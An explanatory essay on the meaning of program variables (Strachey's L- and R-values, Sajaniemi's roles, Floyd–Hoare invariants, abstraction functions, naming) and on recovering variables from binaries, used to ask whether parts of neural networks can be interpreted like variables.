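# What program variables mean, and whether parts of neural networks can be interpreted the same way

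## What is a program variable, and what is a unit in a neural network?

In computer programming, a variable is a name tied to a storage place whose value may change while the program runs. Programmers treat variables as standing for things, such as a running total or the last reading from an instrument. An artificial neural network consists of many simple elements, called units or neurons, that each hold a number. It gets its abilities from examples instead of written instructions. Researchers who study the inside of these networks often say that a part stands for something, much as a programmer would say of a variable. Whether this can be correct in the same way depends on what a variable's meaning consists of. The word "meaning" covers several things, which a very small program can illustrate.

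### A program that averages temperatures

The program below reads temperatures one at a time until it reaches a stop signal, here the number 9999, and then prints their average.

```
total := 0
count := 0
read latest
while latest is not 9999:
    total := total + latest
    count := count + 1
    read latest
if count > 0:
    print total / count
```

The symbol := stores the value on the right in the variable on the left. Beginners' courses often use programs like this. LibreTexts' *Example Computing Averages* has one for grades, with the same stop value and the same check on the count, which prevents dividing by zero when there are no grades to average.

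Suppose the readings are 12, 15 and 18. Each time execution reaches the line that begins with "while", the three variables hold these values:

| Arrival at the "while" line | latest | total | count |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 15 | 12 | 1 |
| Third | 18 | 27 | 2 |
| Fourth | 9999 | 45 | 3 |

On the fourth arrival the loop ends, and the program divides 45 by 3 and prints 15. (At that moment latest holds a number that is not a temperature at all, so even in nine lines of code the obvious description of a variable has an exception.)

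In ordinary talk, "the variable total" can mean a name, a location or a value. Christopher Strachey, a computer scientist at Oxford, distinguished the three in lectures he gave in 1967, which were published in 2000 as *Fundamental Concepts in Programming Languages*. In the line total := total + latest, the word total on the right stands for a number, which is 27 when the third pass begins, while the same word on the left stands for the place where the result is stored. Strachey called the place the L-value and the number the R-value, after the left and right sides of the assignment. An assignment changes the R-value but not the L-value.

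Formal semantics, the field that gives programs mathematically exact meanings, writes this separation as two functions. Tarlecki, in *Semantics & Verification*, calls them the environment, which maps names to locations, and the store, which maps locations to numbers. Let the environment map total to a location ℓ, and let σ be the store at the start of the third pass, so that σ(ℓ) = 27. The assignment produces a new store σ′ with

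σ′(ℓ) = 45, and σ′(m) = σ(m) for every other location m.

The environment has not changed. The new store no longer contains the 27, and no one could work out from it that the earlier readings were 12 and 15 rather than, say, 13 and 14.

Names and locations do not correspond one to one either. Strachey pointed out that one name can refer to different locations in different parts of a program, and that in some languages two names can share a location, so that an assignment to one changes the other. The name may no longer exist when the program runs on hardware. Course notes from the University of Manchester describe identifiers as useless at that stage unless someone is using a debugging tool. The location and the way the program uses it persist through the run.

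### Why a variable in mathematics is different

As an equation, `total = total + latest` is true only if `latest` is zero. Mathematicians expect a letter to stand for the same thing throughout a formula, and Strachey found it curious that such letters are called variables, since their most important property is that they stay fixed. In a language with assignment, a name may not have the same value each time it appears. Even `x = x` may be false, because something may have changed `x` between the two times it was read. Strachey therefore let the name stand for the location where the value is stored, which stays the same.

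*The Development and Use of Variables in Mathematics and Computer Science* (Beynon and Russ, 1989) compares three uses of nearly the same string of symbols. In a procedural program, x := y + 34 is an action performed once, at a particular moment. In mathematics, x = y + 34 picks out a set of pairs of numbers, without reference to time. In a spreadsheet, the formula stays in force, so x changes whenever someone changes y. According to the paper, mathematical variables also once involved time. The phrase "variable quantity" arose for things that changed, such as the velocity of a moving body, and Newton thought of his variables as flowing in time. The mathematical variable became an unchanging placeholder later, with work such as Bolzano's of 1817 on continuity. In this respect, a variable in a running program is closer to Newton's than to the one in a modern algebra book.

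### Three things called meaning

The formal semantics of the programming language gives one answer to what the variable total means. The textbook chapter *Denotational Semantics* describes the general idea as mapping programs to precise mathematical objects, such as integers and functions. *Meaning and Reference in Programming Languages* (2025) compares several styles of doing this. For the line total := total + latest, an operational semantics gives a step that takes the machine from one state to another that differs only in the value of total. A denotational semantics gives a function from states to states. An axiomatic semantics gives a rule about what must be true before the line for something to be true after it. If total is to equal 45 after the line, for example, total + latest must equal 45 before it. Temperature does not appear in any of these descriptions. The formal meaning of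 the variable itself is a location and, through the store, a number.

A programmer explaining total to a colleague would say that it keeps the sum of the readings so far. This is its role, the job it does in the program. The table shows this: each time the program reaches the "while" line, total equals the sum of all the readings before latest. Programmers call a statement that is true every time the program reaches a given point an invariant. The role depends on the whole program, so a single line isn't enough to determine it. If someone inserted total := 0 at the top of the loop, the line total := total + latest would keep the same formal meaning, but total would no longer accumulate anything, and on the readings 12, 15 and 18 it would finish at 18.

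The variable total also stands for something in the world. If the readings come from a thermometer in a greenhouse, total stands for the sum of the temperatures measured there since the program started. If the same program is given grades instead, total stands for a sum of grades, but its formal meaning and role don't change. If the thermometer sticks and gives a reading of 12 degrees when the air is at 2, the program still follows its formal semantics and total still accumulates the readings, but the result is false as a statement about the greenhouse.

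Computer scientists sometimes confuse the formal meaning of an identifier with what it refers to in the world, which is a central complaint of the philosopher of computing Brian Cantwell Smith in *Computational Reflections* (2026). In a program that calculates pay rises, the official "semantic value" of an employee's identifier is a record in memory rather than the employee. Smith gives the example of two universities, Michigan State and Montana State, that have accidentally been given the same label, MSU. A program that compares labels will report that a student at one and a student at the other attend the same university, which is correct by the standard semantics of the language but wrong about the students.

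*Meaning and Reference in Programming Languages* uses the philosophy of language to reach a similar conclusion. A variable called temp may well represent an outside temperature, but the semantics of the programming language does not make it do so. At most, that semantics and a developer's intentions together pick out the operations of a machine. The paper limits this claim to simulations and sets aside programs that continuously interact with their surroundings, so it does not quite settle the case of a program with a live thermometer attached. The general point still holds, because the temperature program's code is the same whether the numbers come from a greenhouse or a grade book.

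Software engineers have tended to care more about the worldly sense. In *Making Software Meaningful*, Meng, Namazov and colleagues (2026) recall an exchange in which Edsger Dijkstra said that all a computer can do for us is manipulate symbols, and Terry Winograd replied that the computers he knew of issued payroll checks and kept his car's brakes from locking. Meng and colleagues side with Winograd and place a program's true meaning in the domain where people use it. Programmers put some of that meaning into the code through the names they choose. In *How Many Realities Fit Into a Program?*, Speicher, Nonnen and Mügge observe that identifiers contain knowledge of at least two areas, the application and the technical machinery. In the temperature program, the names latest, total and count all describe roles, and the word temperature never appears in the code. A reader with only the code could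 work out the formal meaning completely and the role with a little thought. To learn what total stands for, they would need to see the thermometer or ask the person who connected it.

### Units, weights and directions

The units in a neural network have no names to begin with. Each unit holds one number, its activation, and each connection between two units has a weight, a positive or negative number that measures the connection's strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry explains that a receiving unit's activation is a weighted sum, found by multiplying each sending unit's activation by the weight of its connection and adding up the results. Usually a simple function adjusts this sum, for instance by squeezing it into the range from 0 to 1 or by setting it to zero below some threshold. The units form layers. Input units hold the data, output units hold the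 result, and the units in between are called hidden units.

A small network can average three temperatures. It has three input units for the readings r₁, r₂ and r₃, and a single hidden unit that computes r₁ + r₂ + r₃. The hidden unit connects to the output unit with a weight of one third, and both units omit the final adjustment. For readings of 12, 15 and 18, the hidden unit has activation 45 and the output is 15. It seems reasonable to label the hidden unit "total". No unit corresponds to "count", because the number of readings is built into the weight of one third, which stays the same whatever the readings are.

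A second network has two hidden units. One computes 2r₁ + r₃, the other computes r₂ − r₁, and the output unit adds the two and divides by three. On the same readings, the hidden units have activations 42 and 3, and the output is again 15. The output is the correct average for any three readings, because the −r₁ in the second hidden unit cancels the extra r₁ in the first. No unit in this network holds the total, 45, but it can be recovered by adding the two hidden activations.

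Researchers treat a layer's activations as a vector with one number per unit, here (42, 3). The vector marks a point in a space with one dimension per unit, and a direction in that space gives each unit a relative weight. In the second network, the direction that weights both hidden units equally gives the total, which neither unit gives alone. Cognitive scientists in the 1980s would have called this a small distributed representation, meaning that one item is spread over several units.

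Much current work goes further and assumes that trained networks are organised by directions. In the formulation of *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), a layer's activation vector is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a strength that depends on the input:

a(x) = f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + …

Here x is the input, each φ is the direction of one "feature", and each f measures how strongly the input shows the corresponding pattern. This is a hypothesis about what networks learn, and their construction does not guarantee it.

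*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) compares neurons that interact through their weights to variables that interact in a program. A unit resembles a storage location because it stays in place while the number it holds changes from one input to the next. The resemblance is loose, though, because the two networks above receive all three readings at once and recompute every activation for each input, so no activation accumulates over successive passes as the variable total does. Networks with recurrent connections are closer to programs in this respect because they feed hidden activations back in at the next step.

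### Training, and language models

People rarely set weights by hand. They collect examples, here triples of readings with their correct averages, and start with random weights. The most widely used method, backpropagation, compares the network's output on each example with the desired output and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes hundreds of thousands of such rounds as typical. Both of the averaging networks above would give the correct average for every example, and so would infinitely many others that divide the calculation differently among their hidden units. The examples specify only inputs and outputs, so they can't be used to choose between these networks.

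The networks behind current chatbots are language models, which compute, for a given stretch of text, how probable each possible next piece of text is. Most are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and begins by turning each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, and *NEAT* (2025), a paper on tracing concepts to individual neurons, gives the rule for what happens to a token's vector at each layer:

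new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output.

Attention brings in information from other tokens' vectors, and the feed-forward part is an ordinary layer of hidden units. The rule for updating each token's vector has the form total := total + latest, with long vectors in place of single numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

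### What is in question

The programmer who wrote the temperature program decided to include a variable called total, chose its job and what it would stand for, and wrote the other lines to suit. The designers of a network make such decisions only about its inputs and outputs. They decide that the input units hold temperatures or tokens, and that the output is an average or a set of probabilities. For everything in between, they choose a training procedure, which determines the weights. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of attempts to work out the internal mechanisms of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

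A hidden unit's formal meaning is the exact formula for its activation, which anyone with the weights can write down. But nobody has assigned the unit a role or anything to stand for. The question is therefore whether a trained network contains a unit, a direction or a subspace (a set of directions taken together) whose value has the same role across inputs and stands for one identifiable thing, as the variable total does in the program. A further question is what would make such an interpretation correct, since there is no programmer whose intentions could settle it.

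## How do programmers give a variable a stable meaning?

The value of `total` changes as the temperature program runs, but the programmer's description of it, "the sum of the readings so far", stays correct. Programmers have several ways to keep such a description correct, ranging from a well-chosen name, which guarantees nothing, to a proved invariant, which holds on every run.

### Roles

Most variables in small programs fit one of the eleven roles described in Jorma Sajaniemi's *An Introduction to the Roles of Variables*. A role is the pattern in a variable's successive values, including how each new value depends on other variables. How the program uses those values doesn't affect the role. A variable that runs through 1, 2, 3 is a stepper whether the program uses it to look up items in a list or only prints it for debugging.

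The temperature program contains three of the roles, and small additions to it would supply the others:

| Role | How the values arise | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | Never changes after it is first set | The stop signal, if a variable held it |
| Stepper | Moves through a predictable series | count |
| Most-recent holder | Takes the newest item of an unpredictable series | latest |
| Most-wanted holder | Keeps the best item so far | The highest temperature so far |
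| Gatherer | Accumulates the effect of single items | total |
| Follower | Takes over the old value of another variable | The reading before latest |
| One-way flag | Has two values and cannot return to the first | Whether there has been frost |
| Temporary | Holds a value very briefly | The average, just before printing |
| Organizer | A data structure whose items the program rearranges | Readings in the course of sorting |
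| Container | A data structure that gains and loses items | Readings that await processing |
| Walker | Moves through a data structure | The current place in a linked list |

Sajaniemi started from a list of seven roles that Green and Cornah drew up in 1985 for the Programmer's Torch, a proposed tool for maintenance programmers. The list included a counter and a "most-recent" holder but no role for a variable like total. In *Visualizing Roles of Variables to Novice Programmers* (2002), Sajaniemi added the gatherer and several other roles after classifying every variable in 109 Pascal programs from three textbooks. Fixed values, steppers and most-recent holders made up 84 per cent of cases. Gatherers made up between 4 and 8 per cent, depending on the book, and 1.1 per cent of cases fitted no role.

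Later papers give the result as ten roles covering 99 per cent of the variables in novice-level programs. The set has grown from nine roles to ten and then eleven, according to *Changes in the Role Set* on the Roles of Variables Home Page. Textbook programs are unusually tidy, so the 99 per cent figure may not hold for large commercial systems.

Knowing a variable's role changes how a programmer reads the lines that contain it. If x is a most-recent holder, the comparison x > 0 may check whether the user typed an acceptable number. If x is a stepper that counts down, the same comparison detects when it has finished. The programming language treats both cases alike, and Sajaniemi complained that existing teaching software did too.

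Different people can assign different roles to the same variable. Sajaniemi's example is a variable that takes the values 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, where each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. A mathematician who knows this Fibonacci sequence by heart may see a stepper, since every value is predictable. A beginner who has just learned the rule may see a gatherer. Byckling and Sajaniemi's *Using Roles of Variables in Teaching* therefore calls roles cognitive rather than technical concepts. The Roles of Variables Home Page's *Using Roles of Variables in Programming Education* advises teachers not to criticise a student's choice of role unless it is clearly wrong.

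Two studies give some evidence of how far people agree on the roles of variables. *Roles of Variables and Learning to Program* (Sajaniemi, 2005) describes a study in which thirteen professional programmers sorted cards representing the variables in five short programs. They mentioned fourteen different sorting principles, but mostly grouped the variables by behaviour, as the role scheme does. In another study, computer science teachers learned the roles from a web tutorial and then labelled variables in short programs. They recognised gatherers only 60 per cent of the time, but this rose to 94 per cent when the researchers excluded variables with more than one plausible role.

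Software can also do much of this work. In *Assessing Roles of Variables by Program Analysis*, Bishop and Johnson describe a tool they wrote that checks a student's role labels by tracing where a program assigns and uses each variable. It was right about all seventeen sample programs they tried, though these were clear examples of the roles. They also came to doubt that a variable's role is independent of how it is used, and several of their tests depend on use. A role therefore seems to be mostly a fact about the code, though borderline cases leave room for judgement.

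Roles were meant for teaching, and the main test of them was a classroom experiment reported in Sajaniemi and Kuittinen's *An Experiment on Using Roles of Variables in Teaching Introductory Programming* (2005). Ninety-one first-semester students in Finland took a five-week Pascal course in three groups. The first group took the traditional course, and the second was taught about roles throughout. The third was also taught about roles, and used PlanAni to animate four programs. PlanAni draws each variable according to its role, such as a stone for a fixed value. The other two groups stepped through the same programs in an ordinary debugger.

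In the final exam, students had to summarise a short program. Earlier research had found that programmers with good comprehension mix statements about the code ("variable w") with statements about its subject ("patient's weight"). The traditional group wrote significantly fewer mixed summaries than the other two groups (χ² = 10.773, p = 0.0046). Mixed summaries are an indirect measure of understanding, and the teachers' marks did not follow the same pattern. Among answers that showed complete understanding, the average mark out of 6 was 4.6 in the traditional group, 5.0 in the roles group and 4.1 in the animation group.

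Byckling and Sajaniemi also filmed ten pairs of students writing a program at the end of the course. The four pairs from the animation group got 11 of 12 subtasks right (92 per cent). The three pairs from the roles group got 4 of 9 right (44 per cent), the same as the three pairs from the traditional group. One pair in the roles group realised they needed a most-wanted holder but struggled to code it. Ten pairs are too few for a significance test, but in this sample lectures about roles did not make students' programs more correct unless the students also watched animations of the roles.

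### Invariants

The variable total would still be a gatherer if the loop added every reading twice. To rule out such mistakes, a programmer needs a more exact statement of what total holds and a proof that the program keeps that statement true.

Robert Floyd's *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967) proposed attaching a statement about the variables to each connection in a program's flowchart. Each statement should be true whenever execution passes along its connection. Floyd called the full set of statements an "interpretation" of the program. Since anyone could attach any statement, he required that if the statement before a command is true, the statement after it must be true too. If every command meets this condition and the program starts with a true statement, every later statement is true when execution reaches it. The programmer only has to write one statement at each entrance and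 one in each loop, which are enough to derive the rest.

Tony Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, carried the method over from flowcharts to program text in 1969. Hoare wrote

P {Q} R

to mean that if P is true before the program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. His axiom for assignment is the rule of axiomatic semantics that works back from what must be true after a line to what must be true before it. For a loop that repeats the commands S as long as the condition B is true, Hoare's rule is:

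If (P and B) {S} P, then P {while B do S} (P and not B).

P is the loop invariant. If one pass through the loop preserves it, then any number of passes will.

For the temperature program, let r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on be the numbers that the program reads, in order, with the stop signal as the last of them. The invariant at the "while" line is:

If count is n, then total = r₁ + … + rₙ and latest = rₙ₊₁.

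On the first arrival, count is 0, the sum has no terms, total is 0, and latest is r₁, so the invariant is true. Now suppose it is true on some arrival and latest is not 9999. The loop body will raise count to n + 1, so total must become r₁ + … + rₙ₊₁. By Hoare's axiom, total + latest must have that value before the assignment, and it does, because total is r₁ + … + rₙ and latest is rₙ₊₁. The last line of the body then reads rₙ₊₂ into latest, and the invariant is true again. When the loop ends, latest is the stop signal, so r₁ to rₙ are all the temperatures and total / count is their average.

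The invariant is true at the "while" line, but not everywhere in the loop. On the third pass, after the program updates total but before it updates count, the two variables hold 45 and 2. If a second program read them then, it would compute an average of 22.5. On every pass, total and count lose their meanings after the first update and regain them after the second.

The proof also relies on ordinary arithmetic, which a computer may not follow exactly. Hoare lists three ways a machine might handle a sum that is too large for it. If the machine's largest whole number is 9999, adding a reading of 15 to a total of 9990 might never finish, might leave total at 9999, or might wrap round and leave it at 5. In the last two cases, the code is unchanged but total no longer holds the sum of the readings.

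The invariant also doesn't show that the loop will ever end. To prove that, Floyd finds a quantity that gets smaller with each step and cannot do so for ever. One of his examples adds up the n elements of an array (a numbered row of storage cells). Filliâtre's *Program proofs from Floyd's Assigning Meanings to Programs (1967)* rewrites this example for a proof tool. Its invariant closely resembles the one for total, and its shrinking quantity is n minus the current position. The temperature program has no such quantity, because it stops only if someone eventually enters 9999.

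A program has many invariants, and most, such as "count is never negative", are of little interest. Floyd's condition rules out false statements, but it doesn't determine which statement best expresses what total is for, so the programmer has to choose. Hoare recommended writing such statements down as the most rigorous way to document what a piece of code does.

### Abstraction functions

Programmers often want to keep track of something that memory cannot hold directly. Suppose the greenhouse program should also remember the set of different temperatures seen so far. A set has no order and no repetitions, whereas memory consists of numbered cells. The programmer could use an array a, together with a variable m for the number of cells in use, and adopt this rule for reading them:

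abs(a, m) = {a[1], a[2], …, a[m]}

Hoare (1972), in *Proof of correctness of data representations*, offered a way to simplify correctness proofs using functions like abs, now usually called abstraction functions. An abstraction function maps the concrete storage to the abstract value. The direction matters because many states of the storage can represent the same value. When m is 3, an array that begins 12, 15, 18 and one that begins 18, 12, 15 both represent the set {12, 15, 18}. Cells after the first m may hold leftover numbers, which represent nothing.

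For every operation on the set, the programmer writes an operation on the array and has to show that the two agree. To add a temperature x, the program searches the first m cells for it. If x is absent, the program raises m by one and stores x in a[m]. Writing a′ and m′ for the array and the variable afterwards, the requirement is:

abs(a′, m′) = abs(a, m) ∪ {x}

In words, changing the array and then reading off the set must give the same result as reading off the set and then adding x to it. The program can remove x by copying the last used cell over the one that holds x and lowering m by one. If x were in the array twice, however, it would still be in the set after the removal. Here too the program needs an invariant, namely that the array contains no repetitions between operations, and the procedure for adding temperatures must preserve it.

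A representation that looks natural can fail this kind of requirement. Total and count determine the average, so the pair could be taken to represent it. Then (45, 3) and (30, 2) would both represent 15. If the next reading is 18, the first pair becomes (63, 4), with an average of 15.75, and the second becomes (48, 3), with an average of 16. No rule could give both answers from just the average 15 and the new reading 18. The program is therefore updating a sum and a number of readings, not a stored average. It can calculate the average from them whenever there has been at least one reading.

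### Using a variable for something else

Most programming languages let a programmer reuse a variable for a second purpose. Sajaniemi calls this a role change and distinguishes two kinds. In a "proper" change, the last value from the first role is the first value for the second, as when a program reads a number from the user into a variable and then counts down from it. In a "sporadic" change, the program discards the old value and replaces it with an unrelated one. Sajaniemi considers this sometimes a bad practice by programmers who hope to "save" memory.

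Suppose that someone wants the temperature program to print a row of five dashes before the average, and uses count to do it. They insert these lines after the loop:

```
count := 5
while count > 0:
    print "-"
    count := count - 1
```

The program now prints five dashes and no average. At the line "if count > 0", count is 0, so the program behaves as if there had been no readings. Each line does what the language definition requires. The invariant of the first loop still holds at that loop's "while" line, and count is a stepper in both loops. But count holds the number of readings in the first loop and the number of dashes still to print in the second, and the last two lines of the program rely on it being the number of readings.

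A programmer can avoid this by adding a variable called dashes. Or they can write down that count must equal the number of readings when the final "if" begins, and anyone who tries to prove that statement will find the error.

### Names

Roles, invariants and abstraction functions don't depend on variable names, but people reading code usually start with the names. Speicher and colleagues point out that a name can be informative without representing a thing, because programmers can also understand it through the consistent way other programmers use it. For example, a programmer who sees `open` and `close` expects some kind of interaction to be possible only after `open` and before `close`. Similarly, someone who sees `total` expects a gatherer, though the language would allow `total` to hold anything.

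The expectation a name creates helps if it is correct. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which descriptive names helped people find certain defects faster, though the benefit depended on the task and the reader's experience. It also cites research that found misleading cues in code can give programmers a false first impression of it.

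A misleading variable name can be worse than a meaningless one. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) describes an experiment in which Avidan and Feitelson showed people functions with either the developers' original variable names or letters such as a, b and c. Some of the original names were so misleading that readers did better with the letters. The 2021 paper notes that the developers presumably had not meant to mislead anyone.

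Language models that work with code depend on names too. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) replaced the names in programs and changed nothing else. GPT-4o recognised one program as the game Minesweeper when it had its original names, but without them the model only described updates to a grid line by line. Across a collection of such programs, GPT-4o's score for summaries fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, and DeepSeek V3's fell from 87.7 to 76.7. GPT-4o's score fell less, from 73.4 to 70.1, on solutions to programming contests, where variable names are typically about two characters long to begin with.

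The drop in summary quality is not surprising, since the names contained information about the code's purpose that appeared nowhere else in it. Le and colleagues also asked models to predict a program's output, which does not depend on names. First-attempt accuracy still fell, from 85.7 to 76.1 per cent on the first collection and from 85.4 to 71.2 per cent on the contest solutions. They argue that familiar names help a model recall similar code from its training, so it has less need to work through the steps.

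Shen and colleagues then tested misleading names. They took the names from one program and put them into an unrelated one, without changing what the second program did. Performance generally fell as names became less informative and then misleading, and the models' answers often shifted towards the program that the names came from. Neither prompting nor further training removed the effect, though it was smaller when nearby code was enough to determine the answer without the name. The models in this study, among them GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, are much less capable than those of late 2026, so the size of the effect may differ in current models.

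*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports a related error in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, which kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed readable code from a deliberately scrambled version. The paper also cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that misleading names harmed code models' performance more than random strings did, much as the original names in Avidan and Feitelson's experiment were worse than letters.

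Programmers can mislead themselves in the same way. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained about "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a researcher would like a program to do. He wrote that researchers who call the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND are "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question". He suggested renaming it G0034 and seeing whether they could still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding. *Truly Part of You* (Read the Sequences) gives another of his examples, a program that stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind as a link between two labels, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. Renaming the second label G1073 leaves the program working exactly as before but makes it look much less impressive.

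*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) applies the phrase to how people describe the performance of AI systems. One example, from a talk summarised in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), is saying that a program "reads" when it extracts information from texts. The complaint applies equally to the labels researchers give to parts of neural networks.

The temperature program does fairly well on McDermott's test. If total, count and latest are renamed G1, G2 and G3, the invariant can still be proved, and a patient reader can still work out that G1 holds a sum and G2 the number of items in it. Sajaniemi made a similar point with an animated program that finds the average and maximum of its inputs. Its variables had nonsense names, but pictures of their roles showed what each was doing. But if the programmer had named the final average plantHealth,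 studying the renamed code would not reveal anything about plants. Compilers often create a version of this test by leaving variable names out of the machine code.

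## How is the meaning of a variable recovered when its name is gone?

A compiler translates source code into machine instructions. The resulting file, called an executable or a binary, normally lacks the variable names. Reverse engineers study these files without the source code, often to find out what malware does or to repair old software. To learn what a variable is for, they have to start from how the instructions use it.

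### The temperature program after compilation

A compiler might turn the temperature program into something like this, with words in place of the numeric codes that a processor reads:

```
      A := 0
      B := 0
      call READ
top:  if C = 9999, go to done
      A := A + C
      B := B + 1
      call READ
      go to top
done: if B = 0, go to end
      C := A / B
      call PRINT
end:  stop
```

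A, B and C are registers, which are storage cells inside the processor. READ puts each new number in C, and PRINT prints the number in C.

Register A holds total and register B holds count. Register C holds latest while the loop runs and the average afterwards. Sajaniemi would call this a sporadic role change, but it does no harm here, because the program doesn't need the last reading again. A variable can also move between a register and memory. If READ needs register A, the compiler has to add instructions that save the total in memory before each call and copy it back afterwards. Some variables have no location. If the programmer had stored the stop signal in a variable called stop, the compiler could write 9999 directly into the comparison and never give stop a register or a memory cell. Strachey's account of a variable as a name for a lasting location fits the source code better than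 the executable.

The invariant still holds. Whenever execution reaches the line marked "top", A is the sum of the first B readings and C is the next reading.

The exact source code does not survive compilation. *DIRE* (Lacomis, Yin and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of a "for" loop and a "while" loop, with different variable names, that compile to identical instructions. A decompiler, a tool that translates an executable back into something like the C programming language, has to pick one of the two. It may also add variables. Decompilers commonly turn "return x + 5" into code that sets a new variable, v1, to x + 5 and then returns v1.

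Reverse engineers therefore have to do two things: divide the registers and memory into variables, and work out what each variable is for.

### Dividing memory into variables

*Analyzing Memory Accesses in x86 Executables* (Balakrishnan and Reps, 2004) describes value-set analysis, a method for finding variables. A lecture on UC Riverside's *Static Binary Analysis* calls it the foundation of many modern tools. Value-set analysis relies on a convention that most compilers follow: each global variable has a fixed address, and each local variable sits at a fixed distance from the start of its procedure's stack frame, the block of memory the procedure uses while it runs.

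Balakrishnan and Reps illustrate the method with a short C program. It fills the first five elements of a ten-element array from one global variable and the last five from another, and then returns the first element. The analysis goes as follows:

1. It collects every fixed address and distance that appears in the instructions. Here these are the addresses 4 and 8 for the global variables, and positions 0, 4 and 24 in a stack frame of 44 bytes.
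2. It treats the memory from each such position up to the next as one variable-like piece, or "a-loc". The stack frame splits into pieces of 4, 20 and 20 bytes. The 4-byte piece is a pointer (a variable that holds an address), and the other two are the halves of the array. Registers count as a-locs too.
3. For each instruction, it works out a set that includes every value each a-loc could hold at that moment. It records a set as a range with a step size, such as "from 1000 to 1004 in steps of 4". Without the step, the set would include 1001, an address that straddles two variables.
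4. It deals with loops without running them. One register holds the address of the next element to fill and goes up by 4 on each pass. Once the analysis detects this growth, it assumes there is no upper limit, which would mean that the loop might overwrite anything further along in the frame.
5. It looks for fixed relations between registers to restore the limit. In the example, the address always equals the start of the frame, plus 4, plus 4 times the number of completed passes. Inside the loop that number is between 0 and 4, so the register can hold only five addresses, all in the first half of the array.

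The analysis can now establish that the returned value depends on one global variable and not on the other. The same group's tool for analyzing source code could not, because it treated the array as a single object. Dividing the array into two pieces describes how the program uses it better than the programmer's declaration of one array does.

In *DIVINE*, Balakrishnan and Reps combined value-set analysis with a method for finding the internal structure of larger data objects. In initial experiments, the combination correctly identified 88 per cent of local variables and 89 per cent of the fields in objects that programs create as they run. Earlier techniques had found 83 per cent of the local variables and none of the fields.

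The instructions don't always show where a variable ends. *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (Chen, Lacomis and colleagues, 2021) describes an array of three one-byte characters followed by an unused byte, which the compiler added so that the next variable starts at a convenient address. A decompiler can't distinguish this from an array of four characters whose last element the program never uses.

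In the temperature program, value-set analysis would find that B can be 0, 1, 2 and so on at the top of the loop, and that A can be any number, because READ could return anything. That is correct, but it doesn't show that A is a gatherer. To see that, a person has to look at the instruction A := A + C and notice that nothing resets A between passes.

### Predicting names

Decompilers label most variables with placeholders such as v1 and v2, but some apply naming rules. According to *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026), the decompiler DREAM and its successor name variables after known procedures that use them, so the two variables passed to a standard text-copying procedure may be named as the source and the destination. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (2026) found that such methods mostly cover known functions and special cases, and that naming arbitrary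 variables is mainly done with trained models.

Training a model to name variables requires many examples of decompiled code paired with the original names. To produce these automatically, Lacomis and colleagues collected open-source C programs from GitHub and compiled them with debugging information, an optional record of the original names and types. They decompiled each program once with this record and once without it. Because the two versions could differ in structure, the researchers matched variables between them by the addresses of the instructions that use them. This produced about 3.2 million functions from 164,632 binaries.

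DIRE, a neural network, reads the decompiled text and its grammatical structure and proposes a name for every variable. It gave exactly the original name 74.3 per cent of the time. Its accuracy was 85.5 per cent for functions that also appeared in the training data, often because many programs include the same libraries, and 35.3 per cent for functions that did not.

Chen and colleagues' system, DIRTY, predicts types as well as names. A type is the kind of data a variable holds, such as a whole number or a point with two coordinates. DIRTY uses the number of bytes a variable occupies to rule out many types. On a new dataset, it recovered 66.4 per cent of names and 75.8 per cent of types, but only 36.9 per cent of names and 56.4 per cent of types in functions that weren't in its training data.

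Pal, Bajaj and colleagues (2024), in *Len or index or count, anything but v1*, found that 79.9 per cent of DIRE's test set and 65.5 per cent of DIRTY's overlapped with the training data. They built a larger dataset without duplicate functions and a model called VarBERT, which they first trained on 5.2 million functions of human-written source code. VarBERT matched the original name about 54 per cent of the time, and compiler optimisation made little difference. Accuracy fell to between 40 and 46 per cent when the test and training functions came from different binaries. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) notes that an earlier version of VarBERT reached up to 84.15 per cent, but Won, Ma and Jin (2026), in *REBENCH*, list that version as tested on DIRE's dataset, where much of the test set overlaps with the training data.

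Pal and colleagues also trained all three systems on the same part of their dataset. VarBERT scored 50.7 per cent, DIRTY 38.0 and DIRE 35.9. DIRTY's score included variables that the decompiler had invented, where predicting a placeholder such as v2 counted as correct. Without those variables, DIRTY scored 18.6 per cent.

Exact matching is a harsh test, however. Won and colleagues cite a finding by Feitelson and colleagues that two developers independently choose the same name for an identical function only 6.9 per cent of the time. A model that outputs "length" instead of "len" fails the test even though it has recovered the variable's meaning. The choice of dataset affects scores at least as much. One function-naming system scored 0.715 out of 1 on its own test data and less than half that in another group's comparison. Won and colleagues built their benchmark so that later systems could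 be compared fairly. Its inputs are code decompiled from binaries without debugging information, with the decompiler's mistakes left in.

General-purpose language models have not solved this problem. *REFORGE* (2026) asked seven of them to name functions, a closely related task, and measured how many words each answer shared with the original name. Average scores were between 0.18 and 0.29 out of 1, and more than half of the top answers shared no words with the original. Some of these answers were still good, such as "matrix multiplication" for a function named "mat multiply", but a second measure suggested that word overlap underrated only about 8 per cent of all predictions. The models came from very different families but tended to do poorly on the same functions. *REFORGE* concludes that performance is limited mostly by how much information the decompiled code contains.

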